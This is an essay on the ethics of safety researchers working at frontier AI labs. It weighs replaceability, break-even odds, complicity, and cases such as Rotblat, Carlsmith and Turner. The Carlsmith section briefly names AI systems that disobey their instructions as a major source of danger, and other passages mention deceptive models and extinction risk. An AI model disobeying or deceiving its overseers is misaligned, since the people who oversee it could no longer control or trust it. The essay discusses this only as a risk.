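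Some people who had seen Epoch as part of the AI safety movement felt betrayed because it had taken money from funders concerned about AI risk. Others replied that Epoch had never promised to slow AI down and that the founders had been open about their doubts. The case therefore doesn't show that forecasting corrupts people who fear catastrophe. But Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's head, said he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more and now favours faster development on balance. He stayed at Epoch and says its staff hold a range of views.

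Leopold Aschenbrenner is a similar case. After working on safety at OpenAI, he wrote *Situational Awareness*, a widely read forecast that relied heavily on Epoch's work, and founded an investment fund with the same name. Ngo reports that the fund recently invested $400 million in removing a key bottleneck in chip production. A forecaster who knows which shortage is holding AI back also knows that an investor could profit by ending it.

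Other outsiders have kept such knowledge to themselves. Ngo believes that Janus, an independent researcher, knew more than a year before most people that language models do better when they write out their reasoning. She didn't publicise it widely because she worried about speeding up AI. In early 2023 a small group of alignment researchers discussed the same weakness, and how better software around a model could make it more useful, but published nothing. A participant said that people get no credit for steps they don't take, and that the group later had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A lab employee would find this restraint harder, because the company pays her for her ideas and can test them immediately.

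### Whether someone else would do the job

Replaceability is the degree to which another person would do the same work if a candidate declined it. Defenders often say that the lab would hire someone else, but anyone who discounts a job's harm for this reason has to discount its benefits too. If the next candidate would speed up AI 90% as much and do 90% as much useful safety work, the first is responsible for only a tenth of her speed-up and a tenth of her safety benefit.

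This problem applies less to the prediction argument. Whoever gets the job will learn something about AI progress, but the next candidate may have no interest in using it to reduce risk. A safety researcher who would use it well could therefore be hard to replace as a forecaster, even if the lab could easily find another engineer.

Researchers are harder to replace when few people can do the job. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and perhaps 100,000 people doing machine-learning research. A company that hired 30 of those alignment researchers would take a tenth of the field. If one of them refused, the company might leave the job unfilled or hire someone from an independent group. The field has grown since then, so the loss of one person probably matters less now.

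Ellen argues that skill may vary widely even among top engineers, so the person 80,000 Hours sends to a lab could help it scale up much more than a replacement would. He would rather see less talented people join. Rogero adds that someone who justifies the job by being replaceable may end up hoping she isn't too good at it.

Some defenders of lab work think the argument about skill misses a larger effect, which is that if everyone who fears catastrophe refuses to work on frontier AI, people who don't fear it will do the work. One defender thought such a refusal would change the staff's attitudes far more than the pace of progress, and considered that a terrible trade for a short delay. How bad the trade would be depends on whether worried employees change what a company does or mostly adopt their colleagues' views.

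Companies also react to one another, as DeepMind did when Irving brought news of what worked. A researcher who helps one lab catch up may push the others to move faster. Comparing that researcher with the person the lab would otherwise have hired leaves out this effect. Ngo thinks Amodei's early work on scaling at OpenAI helped create the race that Anthropic now says it must take part in. But he credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, which shows that a company can choose not to speed up the race.

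Alignment researchers at several labs defended their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Ngo points out that the most likely replacement was often another alignment researcher with the same excuse. Suppose only three people could build a system, and any one of them could do it alone. Each is right that refusing alone would change nothing, but if all three refused, nobody would build it. Ngo therefore advises people to decide as if they were also choosing for many others.

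### A break-even calculation

One of Rogero's readers argued that the case against lab work fails if labs have even a 20% chance of building a safe superintelligence, because someone who raised that chance to 20.01% would have done something extraordinary. Another reader replied by supposing that researchers at non-profits, given enough time, would have an 80% chance of solving alignment. The gain at the lab would then have to be weighed against any harm to the non-profits' chances.

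If the two efforts succeed or fail independently and only one needs to succeed, the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the overall chance of success is 84%.

1. Raising the labs' chance by 0.01 percentage points helps only when the outsiders fail, which is 20% of the time. The gain is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 points.
2. Lowering the outsiders' chance by x points hurts only when the labs fail, which is 80% of the time. The loss is 0.8x.
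3. The two cancel when 0.8x = 0.002, so x = 0.0025 points.

A fall in the outsiders' chance from 80% to 79.9975% would cancel the gain at the labs. If p is the labs' chance, q is the outsiders' chance and g is the gain in p, the break-even loss in q is g(1 − q)/(1 − p).

A loss this small is easier to judge when expressed as time. Suppose, for illustration, that losing a month would lower outsiders' chance from 80% to 79%. The table shows how much a researcher could speed up AI before she cancelled her own gain of 0.01 percentage points.

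| Labs' chance | Outsiders' chance | Break-even loss for outsiders | Speed-up that causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.0025 points | 1.8 hours |
| 1% | 80% | 0.0020 points | 1.5 hours |
| 20% | 20% | 0.0100 points | 29 hours |
| 20% | 5% | 0.0119 points | 139 hours |

The readers argued mostly about whether labs have a 20% chance of succeeding, but lowering this to 1% barely changes the result. If the outsiders' chance is 5% instead of 80%, the researcher can speed up AI about 76 times as much before she does net harm. The first reader was therefore right that the case against joining depends on a controversial belief that non-profits can succeed where labs will fail.

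The researcher's own contribution matters just as much. If labs have only a 1% chance, she may not be able to raise it by 0.01 points. If she raises it by only 0.001 points, the break-even speed-up in the second row falls from an hour and a half to about nine minutes.

One person's effect on the speed of AI progress is hard to estimate. The adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours assumed that a new researcher adds about 1/6,000 to the field's effort. A year of that work would bring AI forward by about 1.5 hours (8,760 hours ÷ 6,000), which is close to the break-even point in the first two rows. A researcher with ten times as much influence on capabilities would bring it forward by about 15 hours. Assuming her year of work also raised the labs' chance by 0.01 points, she would do net harm if outsiders had an 80% chance and net good if they had 20% or less.

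The calculation does not account for faster progress also giving the labs' own safety teams less time, which counts against the job. It also leaves out that efforts inside and outside the lab are unlikely to be independent, because alignment may turn out to be easy or hard for everyone. The researcher's work at the lab makes a difference only if outsiders fail, and they are most likely to fail when the problem is too hard for her work to help.

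Outsiders' work also protects people only if the companies use it. If outsiders have an 80% chance of finding a solution but companies would adopt it only a quarter of the time, the chance that a solution is both found and used is 20%, and the third row applies. One reader thought labs need alignment researchers on staff to apply what outsiders discover. Rogero replied that a lab's other engineers could probably follow good public instructions, although some companies would still cut corners.

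A forecast that helps outsiders counts for more than one that helps a lab equally. With chances of 20% and 80%, each point added to the outsiders' chance raises the overall chance by 0.8 points, while each point added to the labs' raises it by 0.2. A researcher who accepts these figures has four times as much reason to share her forecasts with outsiders as with her employer, but confidentiality rules make sharing them with outsiders harder.

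### Which jobs are likely to do most harm

Nobody has measured the harm done by different jobs at a lab. The ranking below is a judgement based on how directly the work makes models more capable and how easily the company can use it for that purpose.

| Job | How it could do harm | What limits the harm | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Makes the next model more capable | Another engineer might do nearly the same work | Highest |
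| Alignment | Makes models more useful; makes the company look careful | Choosing topics with little commercial use | Varies widely |
| Forecasting | Shows the company which inputs to buy or improve | Publishing results that don't explain how to speed up | Low to moderate |
| Evaluations | Gives developers targets for training; reassures the public | Finding dangers that delay a release | Low to moderate |
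| Security | Protects a reckless company's lead | Making it harder for others to steal a powerful model | Usually lowest |

Job titles are only a rough guide to whether a researcher's work does net harm. An alignment researcher who makes a model follow instructions better may increase its sales more than many pretraining engineers do, while one who studies how to detect deception in models may add little to their abilities. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings Ellen had complained about, for a software engineer on a human data collection team, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. It kept most of the others and told Ellen that even jobs outside safety can be the best career step for some of its readers.

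Evaluations are riskier than they may seem, because a good test shows exactly where a model fails, and a developer can train on similar tasks until the model succeeds. Mechanize planned to sell both benchmarks and training data for this reason. An evaluator can reduce the risk by keeping the test tasks away from the training teams, which is easier if she works for an independent organisation.

Security staff have the best case that their work does no net harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, they get a powerful system without paying to train it, and they may remove its safeguards. Protecting the weights could help a company stay ahead of its competitors, but it also reduces the number of people who can misuse the model.

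People learn more about AI progress from a forecasting job than from a security job, and forecasting probably does less direct harm than pretraining work. But few forecasting jobs exist, and whether the work does net harm depends largely on who sees the results. If only the company learns how long its researchers wait for chips, it may use that figure mainly to justify buying more.

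## Whether the job is wrong whatever one learns there

A safety researcher might calculate that her job at a lab would do slightly more good than harm and still decide that she has no right to take it. Many people would refuse a job torturing prisoners, for example, even if the next applicant would be crueller. The last premise of the prediction argument is therefore true only if the job reduces risk on balance and doesn't break a moral rule.

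### Three ways to mean "never"

People who say that nobody should work for an AI lab may mean a moral rule without exceptions, a strong default for individuals, or a policy for a whole community.

Elmore comes closest to a rule without exceptions when she says that anyone at a lab who cares about protecting the world will quit. A counterexample can refute such a rule, but good results can't, because people who hold it deny that results settle the question. Suppose thieves are about to copy a model that can design dangerous viruses, and the lab offers a security engineer a three-month job to stop them. Anyone who thinks it would be all right for the engineer to accept doesn't believe that nobody should ever work for a lab. They may believe something narrower, such as that nobody should help make these systems more capable.

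Rogero argues from the harm he expects, so his "No" is easier to read as a strong default. Evidence about a particular job could justify an exception, and evidence that most safety jobs at labs reduce risk would defeat the default. But almost every candidate can find a reason to think her own job is an exception. Suppose only 5% of safety jobs at labs do net good. Suppose also that 90% of people offered a good job can give a plausible argument for accepting it, but so can 50% of people offered a harmful one. Having a plausible argument then raises the chance that the job is good from 5% to only about 9%. If 90% of good jobs but only 2% of harmful ones passed a stricter test, passing it would raise the chance from 5% to about 70%. A record of what earlier members of the same team achieved might be such a test. The argument that one will learn a great deal is not strict enough, because nearly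 everyone who joins a lab can make it.

In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen treats refusal as a community's policy and compares it to a protest, which works better when several people turn up. Such a policy can be right even if a few members could do good at a lab. The public can't check each person's private reasons, so every exception makes the refusal look less serious.

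Evidence that refusal wouldn't change what the labs do, or would leave them with more reckless staff, would defeat Ellen's policy, but one example of an employee who did good would not. A machine-learning expert who gave up capabilities research about ten years ago found it very hard to estimate how much difference this had made. The expert guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made similar choices, but that the labs might have wanted to hire only ten of them. Another forum user thought ten could be plenty, because small teams whose ideas were unpopular at the time often made the breakthroughs.

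### The complicity argument

A person is complicit in a wrong if she knowingly contributes to it, even when someone else is in charge. The complicity argument against lab work has three premises:

1. The labs impose a risk of mass death on people who did not consent to it.
2. Taking part in this is wrong.
3. Learning something useful does not excuse taking part.

#### Risk without consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) supports the first premise with a story about a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Unlike the driver, AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

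Häggström finds the closest precedent in the first nuclear test. Some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Those who studied the question thought this very unlikely but wanted more research, and the Manhattan Project tested the bomb anyway in July 1945.

A critic could accept that AI carries some risk but deny that the risk is large enough to make imposing it wrong. Driving, for example, imposes a tiny risk on strangers and is generally considered acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried a 2% risk, humanity would have a 49% chance of surviving them all (0.98³⁵).

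Consent is also harder to define than the taxi story suggests. If everyone had to agree, each person on Earth could veto any large engineering project. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue, and thinks nothing like this exists. If he is right about what consent requires, lab work could become permissible after a vote without the technology becoming any safer. It's unclear how voters in one country could consent on behalf of people in others.

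Some people who work at labs accept most of the first premise. Just before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the company has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important role in it. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

#### Taking part

Häggström concludes that the companies are acting impermissibly, but he doesn't work out what an individual employee may do. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in 2000 that people share responsibility for what they intentionally do together, even when no single person's contribution makes a difference. One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that each crew added almost nothing to the destruction. On this view, a pretraining researcher can't excuse herself by pointing out that her lab would have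 built the same model without her.

Kutz's idea applies less clearly to someone who doesn't share the project's aim. If a reckless chemical company pays an inspector to look for leaks, the inspector isn't taking part in the pollution, but an engineer who increases the plant's output is taking part, even if he also reports leaks. A security engineer or evaluator at an AI lab can fairly claim to be like the inspector. Many alignment researchers are somewhere between the inspector and the engineer, because the company uses their work both to prevent harm and to sell more capable models.

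Defenders of lab work reply that careful people reduce the risk by taking part. One forum user imagined an Anthropic employee who thinks the chance of doom is 15% if Anthropic builds artificial general intelligence first and 30% if another company does. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of being first. If its presence changes nothing else, the overall risk falls from 30% to about 26%. But competition from Anthropic may make the other companies hurry. If this raises the risk when another company is first to 35%, the overall risk returns to 30% (0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 35% = 30%), and any further increase makes it higher than if Anthropic had never existed. The employee would therefore need to estimate how rivals react as well as how careful her own company is.

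An opponent of the labs rejected this kind of reasoning and compared building such systems to murder. A defender objected that a person lives if nobody kills him, whereas another company may build dangerous AI if Anthropic stops. The opponent replied that if several people are already planning to murder Bob, it is still wrong for someone else to try to murder him in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. This reply meets the objection, because Bob would probably die even if that extra person did nothing. But the comparison fits a company that builds the dangerous system much better than it fits every employee, since someone who joined the murderers to unload their guns would not be a murderer.

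The same opponent defended firm moral rules partly by their results, arguing that people calculate consequences badly and so do better if they refuse to build something that could kill everyone, even when building it seems slightly beneficial. The defender replied that this doesn't settle the disagreement, because people can also disagree about which rules have good results. The opponent accepted that every rule has exceptions. But a firm rule can still be useful to someone who might earn millions by deciding that her case is an exception.

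#### Knowledge as an excuse

Medical ethics gives some support to the third premise. A doctor may not infect people without their consent to learn how a disease spreads, even if the results would save many others. A safety researcher could reply that she isn't creating the risk in order to study it, since the lab will train its model anyway, and that she wants to learn enough to protect the people it endangers. An ambulance driver who speeds through a town also endangers pedestrians without their consent, but most people think she may do so when a patient's life depends on it.

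This defence works only if the researcher has good reason to think her knowledge will protect the people at risk and has no less objectionable way to get it. If her forecasts only help her choose her own research topics, they protect the public very little. The METR team inside Anthropic sees many of the same records as staff but doesn't build anything, which makes it harder to argue that someone had to join the company to gain this knowledge.

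### Williams's chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a new doctorate who can't find work. His poor health limits the jobs he can do. He has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to work to support them all. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but he knows that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research more eagerly.

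Utilitarians judge actions by their total good and bad results, so they would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that each person has a special responsibility for what he does himself, as opposed to what others do. In his view, George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and if he must give up that opposition whenever another person's plans make doing so useful, his life no longer expresses his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

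Williams didn't ask what George might learn at the laboratory. If George could find out how close it was to a new weapon and tell people negotiating a ban, the utilitarian case for taking the job would be stronger. But Williams's objection would remain, because George would still spend his days making weapons he thinks nobody should have. The knowledge would be a stronger reason to work there if he could get it from a job that didn't involve making weapons, such as maintaining the air filters.

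George's choice differs from the choice to join an AI lab in several ways. George knows who will replace him and how that person will behave, whereas someone considering a lab job usually has to guess. His laboratory makes weapons, while AI labs sell products that people use for ordinary work, and most of their staff would regard mass death as a terrible accident. George's deepest commitment is to avoid weapons work, but a safety researcher's deepest commitment may be to prevent a catastrophe. If she thinks she can do that best at a lab, turning down the job could violate her integrity.

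### Rotblat at Los Alamos

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat worked in Liverpool with James Chadwick and followed him to the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb. He had left his wife behind in Poland and feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. He persuaded himself that the Allies needed one only to threaten retaliation. After the war he called this idea folly, because such a threat would not have stopped Hitler.

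Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, in early 1944 and almost immediately learned how hard it was to build a bomb, which he couldn't have known outside. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes him as saying that he could see "the enormous effort which was required" from a country whose resources the war had left practically intact. Since even the Americans were still far from a bomb, he concluded that Germany would not build one in time.

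This is one of the best historical examples of the prediction argument. Rotblat saw how much work a bomb needed, used this to predict a rival's progress, and was right. But he didn't leave, because he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. He says in *Joseph Rotblat* that he kept working, very unhappily, until he learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project long before. This intelligence about Germany settled the matter, and he could not have worked it out from the physics.

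Rotblat had another warning in March 1944, while he was living at the Chadwicks' house. By his account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at dinner there that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was shocked, but stayed for about nine more months.

Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. According to Digital Commonwealth, an online archive that holds an interview with him, American authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash peace movement, reports that security officers had a thick file accusing him of being a spy, and that his belongings disappeared on the train journey home.

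His colleagues therefore couldn't learn from his example when it might have influenced them. Rotblat first gave his reasons publicly about 40 years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). He recalled that the most common reason others gave for staying was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Some put off discussing how the military should use the bomb until after the first test. This should concern anyone who joins an AI lab to learn, since there will always be another result to wait for.

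AI safety researchers are unlikely to get as clear a signal to leave as Rotblat did. He joined because of one enemy's project, and that project ended. A researcher who works at a lab because other companies are racing would lose that reason only if all of them stopped, and she can see that they haven't. But she can resign and explain why the same day, as Coxon did. Rotblat's story supports joining only for a reason that facts could invalidate, and leaving if they do. It doesn't support a rule against joining without exceptions, because he wasn't an absolute pacifist and joined for a reason he then thought sufficient.

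### Carlsmith goes in

Carlsmith started at Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He thinks this work suits him unusually well and may matter in ways nobody foresees. He wanted to learn what his alignment plan was missing, and also to work with the people most likely to carry out such plans. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic than with it.

He concedes to the critics that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, which better instructions would not prevent. He takes seriously the worry that Anthropic is absorbing too much of the safety community's talent, and accepts that he is adding to the concentration, though he thinks it also has some benefits. He doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk, and he sees only one viable defence of building it now, which is that someone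 else would do so anyway. He writes that a wiser world would not allow any of these companies to continue. He also thinks Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

Carlsmith therefore disputes only the inference that if the company acts wrongly, he acts wrongly by working there, because he judges the job by the effects of his own presence. He also supports global limits on AI development. To help protect his independence, he negotiated the right to write without Anthropic's approval about anything except his work there, and he would treat losing this freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. He also intends to manage his finances so that he could quit comfortably.

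Elmore, in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*, stands by her public criticism of Carlsmith for selling out. *Anthropic & Dario’s dream* accepts that Anthropic is honest but argues that its honesty makes it more misleading. Policymakers can easily dismiss people who deny all danger, but they are more likely to believe a company that admits the danger and promises to proceed gradually, with tests that may show a problem without showing how to fix it. If so, thoughtful employees like Carlsmith could do harm by making the company more believable, even though he published his doubts to prevent this.

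### Turner comes out

Alexander Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind in 2026 after trying to change the company from inside. In February the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Turner feared this would include autonomous weapons and AI profiling of ordinary people. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review board, and helped organise a petition that about 250 staff signed. He also met Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who referred it to senior policy staff. Turner says they never gave him an assessment of it.

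In April, Google reportedly signed a contract that discourages mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions. Turner then left without another job. He particularly criticizes colleagues who stayed despite having signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He thinks they should explain how staying fits the pledge, admit that they no longer hold to it, or quit. Hassabis defends taking part in the discussion when safety questions come up. Turner replies that taking part did not produce a single binding limit when it mattered most.

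Turner's experience counts against joining a lab to influence it, but his dispute was about military use, and he doesn't argue that nobody should ever work at a lab. His efforts also had some effect. He persuaded Dean and several others to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, and the New York Times reported that Google employees' signatures had made some officials more wary of relying on Google. Turner also can't know what his colleagues did in private. He infers from the weakness of the contract that Dean didn't threaten to resign.

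Turner did make one correct forecast, that Google would sign a deal on the Pentagon's terms. Senior managers, who knew far more about the company, had assured him that it would not. He disagreed in a memo that cited Google's past compliance with the government, its federal contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. His job gave him people to warn, but the forecast relied heavily on facts that an outsider could have found.

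### Four hard cases

The table applies each meaning of "never" to four people who might have a good excuse.

| Person | Rule without exceptions | Strong default | Community policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who does no capabilities work | No | Perhaps, if she can publish | No, unless the community exempts such jobs |
| Researcher who stays one year to learn | No | Usually no | No |
| Outside evaluator who works inside a lab | Yes, if the rule only covers employees | Usually yes | Yes, if she stays independent |
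| Pretraining researcher who plans to warn the public | No | No | No |

The strict rule is hardest to defend in the forecaster's case. Her work doesn't make models more capable, so anyone who wants to forbid it must object to her helping the company at all. Her contract matters more than her job title, because if only the company may see her forecasts, she becomes part of the work she meant to monitor.

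A researcher who limits her stay to one year contributes less, but if the job is wrong, she still contributes to a wrong. She may also spend much of the year learning to do her job, and knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date within months. Rotblat left Los Alamos within a year, but he had thought almost from the start that his reason for being there had gone. Someone who plans a short stay should therefore commit to a leaving date before she starts.

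The outside evaluator has the best answer to the complicity argument, because the company doesn't pay her and the public can benefit from what she finds. She may still lend the lab some of her reputation. A community that refused to work for the labs would need people like her, because otherwise it would have to rely on the companies for evidence of danger.

A researcher who takes a pretraining job so that she can give a warning later would be doing the work that opponents of the labs most want to stop, and she might never give the warning. One reader of *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues for taking such jobs, because an engineer who builds the models is harder to dismiss than a safety specialist who worries about extinction. Ellen wants more whistleblowers too, and has offered to put them in touch with a lawyer. But he can welcome a warning from someone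 who already works at a lab without wanting anyone to join in order to give one. If ten people join with this plan and only one speaks out, her warning has to make up for the work of all ten.
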